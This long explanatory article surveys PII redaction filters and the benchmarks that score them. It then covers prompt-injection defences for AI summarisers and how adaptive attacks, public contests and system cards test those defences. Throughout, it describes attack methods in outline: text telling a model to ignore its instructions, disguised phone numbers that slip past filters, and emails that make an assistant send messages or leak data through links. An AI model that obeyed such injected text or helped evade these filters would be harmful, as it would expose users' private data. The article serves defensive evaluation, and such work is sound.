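A general language model can follow a written instruction to redact or rewrite text. If told to remove anything that might identify someone, it might return "A transport worker wants her doctor to ring about a health problem." It can handle details that nobody listed beforehand, such as an age or a job, but it is much slower and may change the meaning or mask things inconsistently from one run to the next.

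### Can the text give the filter orders?

A pattern only matches characters, and a name recogniser or token classifier only outputs labels. A general model follows instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can try telling it to leave a name in, much as the planted chats contained instructions for what Clio's extractor should write.

*Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) tested a similar trick as a way to protect people from data collectors. A web page contained text telling the model to ignore its instructions and treat the personal details as fake. In one test, an early Google model correctly extracted 93% of email addresses without such an instruction, and none when the page's main text included one. That model is long out of date, and listing personal details isn't quite the same task as masking them. But a model that overlooks an email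 address when listing details would probably overlook it when redacting too.

Ambiguous wording can defeat every kind of filter except pattern-matching filters, which ignore wording. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) placed easily mistaken names in short texts that also contained harmless instructions. Language models and specialised tools found 20–40% fewer of these names than of more recognisable ones. Most of that drop probably comes from the names, since the study compared two kinds of name, not texts with and without instructions.

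Text can mislead a token classifier by describing a personal detail as something else. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on 178 sentences that did this, for example by calling an email address the title of a painting, and the filter found 68.7% of the details. OpenAI reports no test in which the text tells the filter to skip something, but given its design, the filter would treat such an instruction like any other surrounding text.

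### Thirteen milliseconds

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much delay a filter adds. The team, from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, created 100 artificial resumes for warehouse workers. Each contained nine personal details that a filter should mask and six work-related terms, such as skills and employers, that it should keep. The filters processed every resume three times on an ordinary workstation.

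The team compared patterns alone, Presidio, and two hybrids that used a model to find names and patterns to find everything else. One hybrid used Presidio to find the names. The other, which was faster, used spaCy's name recogniser directly and switched off the rest of spaCy. All four designs also searched for the resume owner's name, which the software already had.

| Filter | Median time | 95% of runs finished within | Personal details caught | Start-up time |
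|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms | 88.9% | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms | 100% | 5.0 s |
| Hybrid | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Fast hybrid | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms | 100% | 1.7 s |

The median call to a language model in a sample workload took 9,120 ms. The fast hybrid would add 13.48 ms, or about 0.15%, which no user would notice. Yashwant and colleagues estimate that a document ten times longer would take about 135 ms, or 1.5% of the model call. Start-up time matters more for services that load the filter afresh for some requests, since a user would notice a five-second delay.

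The speed result is convincing, because even a filter ten times slower would add little to a nine-second wait. The accuracy figures depend much more on the resumes. Each resume contained nine details, including only one name the software didn't already have, which was the name of a reference. The pattern-based filter missed this name every time and caught everything else, so it scored eight out of nine. If each resume had listed a second reference with a phone number, the same filter would have scored nine out of eleven, or 82%.

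The 100% is also weak evidence. The hybrid designs needed the model only to find the reference's name, and every resume took that name from a list of five. The test therefore shows that spaCy can recognise five names, repeated many times in the same position on the same kind of page. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 45%.

The team also adjusted the filters to suit these resumes. SpaCy had mistaken some ordinary words for people, such as "jack" in "pallet jack", so the team added a stop-list of words that cancel a suspected name. With the stop-list, every filter kept all 600 work terms, but it could leave a person called Jack unmasked. The resumes included no such case, and no typing errors or disguised details. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and expect every design to miss some details in real text.

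*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested the same spaCy model on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation and mixed languages. The model found 96.7% of people's names in the tidy texts and 95.1% in the messy ones. At the rate for tidy texts, the fast hybrid would miss about three references in 100 resumes. The model did much worse on place names, finding 72.5% in the tidy texts and 45.7% in the messy ones. In both sets, about a third of the names and places it flagged were wrong, which would mean a lot of over-redaction without a stop-list.

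Other designs had different weaknesses. Presidio found every US social security number in both sets, but its detection rate for credit card numbers fell from 90% to 70%. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, had the best overall score but found only 77.7% of names in the messy texts, and its output was unusable for 14 of those texts. Its detection rate for credit card numbers fell from 100% to 54.3%, mostly because it labelled them as social security numbers. This drop overstates the privacy risk, because a filter that masks both types would still hide the mislabelled numbers.

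Patterns and models miss different things, so combining them makes sense. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a free filter from the US government's National Design Studio that combines them in the user's browser, reportedly in milliseconds. Patterns catch ID numbers, and a small model catches names and street addresses. The filter runs on the user's device, so the original text never reaches the AI company, and a breach like those Dragos found would expose only what the filter had missed.

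Privacy Filter is also small enough to run on a laptop. In an example in the model card, it took 65 ms to process one short sentence, although OpenAI doesn't specify the machine. Redacting with a general model would add far more delay, because it requires an extra model call before or after the main one.

### How one filter can score 96% and 0.58

In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter scored 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of artificial texts in six languages. The score is an F1, which combines precision, here the share of flagged tokens that are really personal, with recall, the share of personal tokens that the filter flags:

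F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.940 × 0.980 ÷ (0.940 + 0.980) = 0.960

Counting by token gives a long address more weight than a short name. When OpenAI counted complete details instead, the F1 was 92.6%.

OpenAI also reports a higher score, 97.4%, after correcting mistakes in the collection's labels. Another OpenAI model reviewed text that Privacy Filter had flagged but that was not labelled as personal, and judged that about 10,000 of these details were personal. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. The correction seems sound, but it could only raise the score. OpenAI tried to use the same method to review details that Privacy Filter had missed, but dropped this because the reviewing model agreed with people only 85% of the time.

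Two months later, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, gave Privacy Filter 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their benchmark has 200 documents with personal details marked by hand. A filter should always mask the mandatory details, such as passwords. Contextual details are ones that may or may not be sensitive, like a phone number that could come from a public directory or a medical record. The team's measure, the R-Score, is

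R-Score = mandatory details masked ÷ (all mandatory details + penalties for partly masked contextual details + penalties for masking harmless text)

A filter gets partial credit for partly masking a mandatory detail. It is usually not penalised for masking a contextual detail completely or leaving it alone, but masking half of one adds 0.5 to the denominator. Masking harmless text adds 1, or 2 if the filter masks everything between two details.

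If a document has ten mandatory details and a filter masks eight of them along with two harmless phrases, its precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. Its R-Score is 8 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.67, and falls to 0.57 if both harmless phrases incur the double penalty. The R-Score is lower than F1 for the same output, which is one reason the difference between 96% and 0.58 shouldn't be read as a loss of accuracy.

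The formula explains only part of the gap. An F1 of 92.6% on complete details corresponds to an R-Score of roughly 0.86 (0.926 ÷ (2 − 0.926)), or somewhat less with double penalties. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the documents and from each benchmark's definition of personal information.

The RedactionBench documents are much closer to office paperwork. Just over half are based on real documents, and the median document has 108 marked details, compared with three in a collection from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. OpenAI also left out any category in PII-Masking-300k that Privacy Filter wasn't designed to find, while the markings in RedactionBench don't depend on any one filter's categories.

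An independent evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), also found large differences between kinds of text. The filter's F1 was 85.5% on a general collection of artificial personal data and 46.4% on artificial medical consultations. In the consultations, it found 82% of the labelled details, but two-thirds of what it flagged didn't match the labels. Some of those false alarms weren't mistakes, because, according to OpenAI, the consultation data labels only details about the person asking the question, so a filter loses points for masking a relative's name.

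OpenAI trained a version of Privacy Filter on a tenth of that collection's training texts, and its token-level F1 rose from 54.5% to 96.2%. A clinic that trained the filter on some of its own labelled notes could expect a similar kind of improvement, though much of OpenAI's gain probably came from the filter learning this collection's unusual rules about what to mark.

The two evaluations also disagree about languages. Uppala reports F1 scores of 4% for names in Persian and 3% in Ukrainian, while OpenAI reports 88% for Arabic and 90% for Russian. OpenAI's texts were artificial and resembled its main benchmark. Uppala used encyclopaedic text, where many names presumably belong to public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is meant to leave alone. Even English names scored only 40% in Uppala's test, so the Persian and Ukrainian scores probably understate how well the filter would work on private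 letters. A company with Ukrainian customers would still need to run its own test.

Changing only the labels can change a detector's score a great deal. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) tested a new detector on the same texts with two sets of labels. The detector found 94.9% of driver's licence numbers according to the paper's own labels and 59.8% according to the original ones. A company's win on its own benchmark therefore deserves scepticism. Constantin (2026) reports in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* that a model from the Lisbon company Opami missed 8.3% of private data on Opami's benchmark, while Google's tool missed 59.5%. Brynjólfsson and colleagues complain that nearly every redaction model has its own list of categories and does best on its own benchmark.

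### What people would mask

People don't fully agree on what to redact either. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact parts of 48 documents. On average, the participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory details and 47.7% of the contextual details, and left 94.1% of the harmless passages alone.

The 47.7% figure is the rate at which participants chose to mask contextual details, although the paper's abstract presents it as a measure of agreement with the labels. Some participants masked nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the results are closer to a split between those extremes than to everyone masking half of the details. Two participants disagreed on whether to mask a given contextual detail about 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory details.

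If people had masked each contextual detail at random 47.7% of the time, pairs would have disagreed about half the time (2 × 0.477 × 0.523). They disagreed less often than that, so they shared some sense of which details were sensitive. Still, no filter could satisfy all of them, and a clinic has to decide for itself whether a patient's job counts as an identifying detail before it can tell whether a filter works.

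A majority vote of the participants' choices scored 0.77. The best general models, with file-editing tools, scored 0.81 on the same 48 documents and 0.71 on all 200. These models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. The participants lost points mainly for masking too much and for imprecise boundaries, which matter less for privacy than missing a password.

### Details in disguise

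OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on artificial examples of details that are harder to spot. Each of the bottom four rows covers several kinds of detail, not just phone numbers.

| How the detail appears | Share found |
|---|---|
| Phone number with a description before it | 91.9% |
| Phone number with a description after it | 57.4% |
| Phone number with no description | 31.8% |
| Digits written as words | 67.4% |
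| Extra spaces inside the detail | 63.1% |
| Spelling alphabet ("charlie oscar lima") | 69.4% |
| "At" and "dot" replacing symbols | 97.6% |

The phone number results show that the filter depends heavily on nearby words. It found nearly all the numbers that followed a phrase like "this is my home landline number", but under a third of those with no surrounding text. A summary that puts contact details in a bare list could therefore be harder to redact than one written in full sentences. The filter is also less reliable when the text explaining what a detail means is far from the detail itself, for example when someone says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later.

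An employee at the housing office could exploit this by asking for the tenant's phone number written out in words. If the rate in the table held for phone numbers, the number would get past a filter on the finished summary about one time in three. Developers could convert number words back into digits before running the filter, but they would have to anticipate each disguise. Masking more aggressively wouldn't fully solve the problem either. With the spelling alphabet, only 27.3% of Privacy Filter's flags were correct, partly because "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like people's names.

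### From missed details to identified people

A filter's recall weights all details equally, so missing Marta's sex counts as much as missing her full date of birth, although the date narrows down who she is far more. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how often an attacker could work out who the text is about.

The researchers began with real combinations of characteristics from US census data, such as date of birth, state, race, marital status and occupation. For each test, they chose a person whom five of these indirect identifiers would single out with over 90% probability, then added an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 wrote a conversation containing these details, such as a medical appointment or a chat with an AI assistant, and a redaction tool processed it. Another copy of GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and guessed the details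 from the redacted text.

Krčo and colleagues set the re-identification risk at 1 if the attacker correctly guessed a direct identifier. Otherwise, a statistical model used the correctly guessed indirect identifiers to estimate the probability of picking out the right person from the US population. They counted anyone with a risk above 0.2 as re-identified, which corresponds to fewer than five possible matches. If the attacker had learned enough about Marta to narrow the search to three people, her risk would be about 0.33 and she would count as re-identified.

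GPT-4.1 wrote some versions with the details in standard form, others with the details disguised by slang, odd formatting or partial masking, and others with the indirect identifiers only implied. For example, Marta could imply that she is 61 by writing that she started working on ferries at 20 and has done it for 41 years. The table gives the share of people re-identified after redaction with some of the tools. Azure is Microsoft's commercial redaction service, and the two language models used a redaction prompt published by Anthropic.

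| Tool | Standard form | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Average of all tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When details were in standard form, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and the attacker's successes usually came from combining indirect ones. Disguising the details raised the attacker's average success rate from 44% to 69%. Tools built on name recognisers did worse mainly because they now missed direct identifiers too. Krčo and colleagues describe language models as more robust to disguise, but the attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 still more than doubled.

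Azure had the lowest rates for explicit details, partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 left more of the original intact. In a smaller comparison across languages, Presidio's rate for standard details rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish, while the rates for GPT-4.1 and Azure barely changed.

The 28% for implied details is arguably the worst result in the table, even though it is the lowest rate. The attacker identified only 32% of people from the original text, because the clues were subtle and there were no direct identifiers such as phone numbers. The tools therefore removed only about an eighth of the risk. A filter that looks for words to mask can do little when no single word gives the fact away. Two of the tools, including Gemini with Anthropic's prompt, had slightly higher rates than no redaction at all, probably by chance in a test of 100 people.

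These percentages are useful mainly for comparing tools. They don't predict how many ordinary people a tool would expose, because the benchmark selects people who are easy to identify. The number of details in a text also affects how many people can be re-identified. When texts contained nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of people after Presidio redacted the texts.

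### Redacting against an attacker

Iterative anonymisation deals with implied facts by testing each draft against a model that acts as the attacker. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The attacker model receives the text and a list of attributes to infer, such as age, job and home town. It would infer from Marta's sentence that she is 61, pilots a ferry and lives in or near Skerrow. A second model receives these inferences and rewrites the text to prevent them, changing as little as possible. It might write, "A woman in her sixties works on a ferry and wants her doctor to ring about her thyroid."

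The attacker then tries again. It can still infer a rough age and an occupation, so the next draft might mention only a woman who works in transport. The process can stop when the attacker's guesses fail or after a set number of rounds. The second model's instructions allow it to generalise details but not invent new ones. For example, it may change "my husband" to "my partner" but not to "my wife".

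Krčo and colleagues tested how much the method depends on the list of attributes. Their benchmark uses 15 attributes, of which six are direct identifiers and nine are indirect.

| Attributes on the list | Standard form | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| All 15 and ten unnecessary ones | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

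Iterative anonymisation did better than any of the one-pass tools when the attacker model had the complete list of attributes to infer. When the list was incomplete or generic, it did no better than some of them and took far more computing. The attacker model checks only for the attributes on its list, so the rewriting model receives no feedback about any others. If the list omits occupation, the final draft can still reveal that Marta pilots the Skerrow ferry.

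Adding ten unnecessary attributes did little harm. (All the rates are even numbers, so each probably comes from 50 texts, and the difference between 2% and 8% would be three people.) A developer who isn't sure what to include should therefore list too many attributes rather than too few. But in real letters the most revealing fact may be one that nobody listed, such as a local prize that Marta won. Krčo and colleagues didn't test an attacker who was free to look for anything.

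The method is also slow. Three rounds with two model calls each would take about 55 seconds at the median call time in the speed study. That would be acceptable for a report that a company publishes monthly, but not for someone waiting for an email summary. Both models also process the original text, so instructions hidden in it might mislead them. The tests with attribute lists didn't cover this problem.

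Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) that no fixed set of instructions suits every task. Medical notes, for example, need to keep exact clinical terms that would be unnecessary in an online comment. Their program starts with a one-line prompt, tries it on sample texts and scores the results for privacy and usefulness. A language model then suggests changes to the prompt, and the program keeps the versions with the best combinations of scores. Across five tasks, the final prompts achieved better trade-offs than existing methods, using models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Nobody has to write each prompt by hand, and the search happens before the system goes into use, so it needn't slow down requests. But the developer still has to supply a way of scoring privacy, which again means deciding beforehand what needs protection.

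### Everyone else in the document

Marta's sentence also contains personal details about Dr Brandt. Many tests overlook people like Brandt because they measure only whether an attacker can learn about the author or main subject. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured protection for each person separately, using 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 short artificial online texts. Together these mention 1,712 people, with 7,040 details that a reader could find or infer about them, such as name, sex, age, nationality and job.

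After each anonymisation method had processed the texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify everyone mentioned and infer their details. The main measure is

collective protection = 1 − (details the attacker can still infer ÷ details in the original)

Suppose the original text reveals five details about Marta and two about Dr Brandt, and the attacker recovers one of Marta's and both of Brandt's. Collective protection is 1 − 3/7, or 57%. Oh and colleagues also average the protection each person gets, which gives 40% (80% for Marta and 0% for Brandt). The average better reflects that Brandt got no protection.

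The widest gap between masking and protection came from a model trained to redact court judgments. It fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but collective protection was only 33%, meaning the attacker could still infer two-thirds of the details from the rest of the text. The measure gives sex or nationality as much weight as a name, and an attacker can often infer someone's sex from a pronoun, so this result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the people were identifiable.

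Iterative anonymisation sometimes protected its intended subject better than other people in the same document. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it on the judgments, protection was 47.2% for the applicant, the intended subject, and 36.2% across everyone in the document. The second figure includes the applicants, so protection for the other people alone was probably even lower. GPT-4.1 achieved 35.9% protection across everyone with iterative anonymisation, and 67.4% when simply asked to redact all personal details.

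The order reversed on the short online texts, where GPT-4.1 achieved 87.0% with iterative anonymisation and 79.9% with simple redaction. Most of the other people in those texts appear through their connection to the author, so hiding the author's details often hides theirs too. For example, changing "married life with Lisa" to "life with others" protects both spouses. Court judgments describe each person more independently. A tenant's complaint about the neighbours may do the same, so a housing office using iterative anonymisation would need to run it for the neighbours as well as the tenant.

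## How are real-time defences tested against attackers who adapt?

A redaction filter that finds 95% of the names in this month's letters will probably find about 95% next month, because the tenants aren't trying to get names past it. But an attacker who is blocked by a defence can reword the attack and try again, so a test has to include attackers who know about the defence and keep trying. It also has to measure how much the defence makes the service worse for everyone else.

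### What a test has to report

Suppose the housing office adds a detector that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. The office needs to know how often attacks succeed with and without the detector, how often it blocks ordinary requests, whether the summaries get worse, and how much longer staff have to wait.

The attack success rate with the defence off matters because the model resists many attacks by itself. Anthropic measured this for its browser assistant with Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, using an automated attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The model alone stopped more than nine attacks in ten, and the original safeguards' further reduction was small enough to be chance. Without the 8.0% figure, a reader might credit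 those safeguards with the model's own resistance.

Testers also have to decide when an attack counts as successful. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests a monitor called Argus and uses a separate program to check whether the attack caused harm. The attack still counts as successful if Argus raises the alarm too late, which is the right rule for leaks because they can't be undone.

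The same paper defines the false positive rate as the share of harmless runs that set off an alert, and utility as the share of runs in which the assistant completes the user's task. A security figure means little without both. *PIArena* (2026) compared eight defences on questions about research papers, a task close to summarising because the model must draw its answer from a long document. One defence, Attention Tracker, let no attacks through, but it scored zero for usefulness even with no attack under way because it blocked practically every document. For summaries, testers should also score the text, since a filter can leave a fluent summary that lacks the paragraph the reader needed.

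Tests should report the median delay and a figure for the slowest 5% of cases, because an average hides the long waits that people notice. Suppose a check usually takes 0.2 seconds but takes 3 seconds or more one time in twenty. An employee who asks for 40 summaries a day will have about two long waits on average. If each reply must pass four such checks, and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Fast redaction filters add only milliseconds, but a check that calls another language model can easily add seconds.

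### Why most alerts can be false

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. A million requests contain 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests:

true alerts = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

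share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

On a test set that is half attacks, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be real. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in live use. For half the live alerts to be real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,500 while still catching 95% of attacks.

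How much this matters depends on what happens after an alert. A human reviewer spending a minute on each of the 10,094 alerts would need about 168 hours. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically, nearly 10,000 harmless requests fail. A less wasteful option is to send only the flagged requests to a second, slower detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. Two detectors trained on similar examples will probably make some of the same mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

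Companies accept some false alarms. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and pass the query to an older model. That figure includes justified triggers, so it isn't a false alarm rate. OpenAI likewise lets users blocked by GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards retry on a less capable model. Neither company designed these safeguards for privacy, but a summariser could similarly answer flagged requests with a model that has no access to the inbox. After a false alarm, the user would then lose some convenience but not the whole summary.

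### Checking a reply while it streams

Chatbots usually stream a reply, displaying it as the model writes it. An output check can run during streaming, but the reader may see a name before the check flags it. Alternatively, the system can hold the reply until the model has finished and the check has passed it. If a summary takes eight seconds to write, the reader then looks at a blank screen for those eight seconds.

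*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains why checks on partial replies tend to react late. Most moderation models were trained on complete replies, so they are more accurate when they have more of the text, and rerunning one every few words repeats a lot of computation. The paper instead proposes a monitor that checks each new token as it arrives. The monitor is trained on 29,000 pairs of requests and replies, with labels on individual tokens that show where the harm begins.

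*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast whether the rest of a reply is likely to be harmful, so that it can stop the model before the harmful text appears. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 88.2 on users' requests and 81.9 on streaming replies. The gap hints that unfinished text is harder to judge, but the two tests used different texts. Both papers deal with harmful content in general. Private details may be harder to forecast, because either a real name or a placeholder could follow "The patient's name is".

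A possible compromise is a short buffer that displays the text twenty words behind the model. This delays the text by under a second and leaves time to mask a phone number. It wouldn't catch the combination of Marta's age in the first sentence, her job in the third and her illness in the fifth, because no twenty-word window contains all three.

Whether to hold a summary until a check has finished depends on who is reading. Nobody waits for a published group summary, so the publisher should always hold it. The housing office should probably hold its summaries too, since staff aren't supposed to see the tenant's details even briefly. Marta is entitled to read her own letters, but a picture or link in her email assistant's output could carry data to a stranger. The assistant could stream the words and hold back only pictures and links until the check has finished.

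### Detectors

Most injection detectors are small classifiers trained on ordinary text and known attacks. They give each document a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Testers run attacks and harmless documents through the detector, then count the attacks it misses and the harmless documents it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents.

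Open-ended summarising is hard for classifiers because ordinary documents often contain instructions. A tenant's letter may ask the office to forward a form to the council, and a page of ferry regulations is mostly instructions. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on whom it addresses and what the user wanted, so a classifier can't determine this from the document alone.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports two defences that both cut attack success from 17.5% to 7.5% but differed in how many tasks the assistant still completed. The assistant completed 40% of its tasks with a conventional classifier and 90% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each probably comes from 40 cases, and the fall in attack success would be only four cases.

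Detectors can also screen the finished reply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against users who try to extract protected information, in campaigns of up to 500 rounds. An output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on a model's judgement eventually failed. Output filters are most dependable when developers know the exact secret in advance, as with a password. They are less dependable for a tenant's letter, because it contains facts that nobody listed and a summary can paraphrase them.

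### Models trained to ignore embedded instructions

StruQ, published in 2024, gives the model its instructions and its data in separate sections, marked off by special markers that the software strips out of any untrusted text. The developers train the model on examples in which the data section contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, shows the model two answers to each example, one that follows the user and one that follows the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta SecAlign is a later version that anyone can download.

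In principle, this approach suits summaries of web pages and email, because a model should never follow instructions in a document it is summarising. The training also adds no extra step when the system runs. The approach can't protect the housing office against its own staff, because their requests arrive in the trusted section.

In *PIArena*'s tests on research papers, a version called SecAlign++ did much better than two common detectors. The score in the table is for answers given without an attack. The fixed attack combines known techniques, and the adaptive one changes in response to the defence.

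| Defence | Type | Answer score | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.28 | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.28 | 22% | 83% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 0.28 | 25% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 0.04 | 1% | 4% |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 0.21 | 1% | 24% |
| DataFilter | Removes instructions from the text | 0.19 | 8% | 3% |

DataSentinel's low attack success rates come from blocking nearly everything. SecAlign++ and DataFilter give real protection, but their answers score a quarter and a third lower, respectively, than the undefended model's. Under the adaptive attack, the answer score fell to zero with both, even though most attacks did not achieve their goal. The scoring may explain part of that drop, but if it doesn't, an attacker who fails to take control of a summary can still ruin it.

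### Separating commands from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, builds on the idea of letting only an isolated model process untrusted text. Another model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The isolated model returns values for the program to use. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before sending anything. If Marta asks for a summary of a web page, the program is "fetch, summarise, display", and nothing on the page can add a step that searches her inbox.

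In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. The usual difficulty is with tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as "do whatever my landlord asks in this email". Summarising rarely involves this, so CaMeL should hinder it less than it hinders the average task, though the study doesn't report summarising results separately.

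Against data theft, separation suits open-ended summarising better than the other two designs because, like controls on outgoing data, it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It can't prevent false summaries, and it does little to protect Clio, because the published summaries can themselves contain the stolen fact. An email assistant would benefit from separation around its tools, a trained model inside, and a detector to catch the crudest attempts.

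### When the attacker moves second

A fixed test set is a list of known attacks that testers run unchanged against every defence. It is easy to run and repeat, but developers can train against it, and it goes out of date. *The Devil is in the Context* found that none of its older attacks succeeded against any configuration, even the one without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. Those attacks could therefore no longer be used to tell whether a defence worked. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model and the undefended assistant.

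An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using both automated and human attackers. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Nasr and colleagues found that adapting the attacks raised their success rate from as low as 1% to over 95% against two defences that add warnings or repeat the user's request in the prompt. The rate rose from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, and StruQ failed in every case they tried. Among the detectors, PIGuard performed best, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it, and over 90% succeeded against three others. Many successful attacks looked like routine office text, so a detector couldn't flag them without many more false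 alarms. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request to summarise and treats any action that appears in both runs as suspicious. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how MELON works and 95% of the time when they did.

These percentages don't predict what would happen to the housing office. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score. The figures don't rank the defences either, because different defences faced different tests. The study does show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence of safety, since attackers who adapt can succeed 96% of the time against a model that known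 attacks beat only 2% of the time.

Later work also found that attackers succeed more often when they adapt. AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 jailbreak attempts on each frontier model it tested, and confirmed that at most 0.2% of those built from fixed templates succeeded. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attackers that revised their wording after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker against several defences on a small open-weight model. Against DataFilter, the attacker succeeded on 49% of tasks with one attempt and 71% with ten.

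*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an assistant's actions against a policy outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one despite being adapted to the defence, and it used only a single handwritten template. The result is encouraging for defences outside the model, but the test needs repeating with an attacker that can learn.

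Some recent results are less bleak than 96%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used 80 simulated office tasks, the same number as Nasr and colleagues. An existing attack broke 2 of them, and the paper's adaptive attacker broke 6 with a budget of only 25 queries. Better models and the small query budget may each explain part of the difference from 2025. But in the paper's main tests, resistance fell as the attacker got stronger, and the paper concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

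### Public contests

People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time. The participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time, though it took only one of them to succeed for the group to be counted as successful.

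*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for, and could revise them after each result. The contest covered several defences and models, and 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks. An attack succeeded completely only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to detect it, and the assistant then sent the right content to the right address.

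Scoring those steps separately is useful because a low overall success rate can have very different causes. If most emails fail only because the assistant never retrieves them, the defence has contributed little, and a better-written subject line could be enough to get an attack through. The published collection is a good source of realistic attacks, but it has been a fixed test set since its release.

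In a smaller public challenge, people sent emails to an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held a secret. Willison (2026) reports that nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts, and takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training is making such attacks much harder. The assistant also had a short list of rules against revealing secrets or obeying emails. The result is decent evidence that the assistant resists casual attackers, but weaker evidence that it would resist a skilled team with a large computing budget. The same model did far worse in another test.

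### What the 2026 system cards report

Several system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with new models, now give prompt injection results, but a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and over 99% with 100. The shortfall at 100 suggests that some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attack, so assuming independence gives a worst-case estimate.

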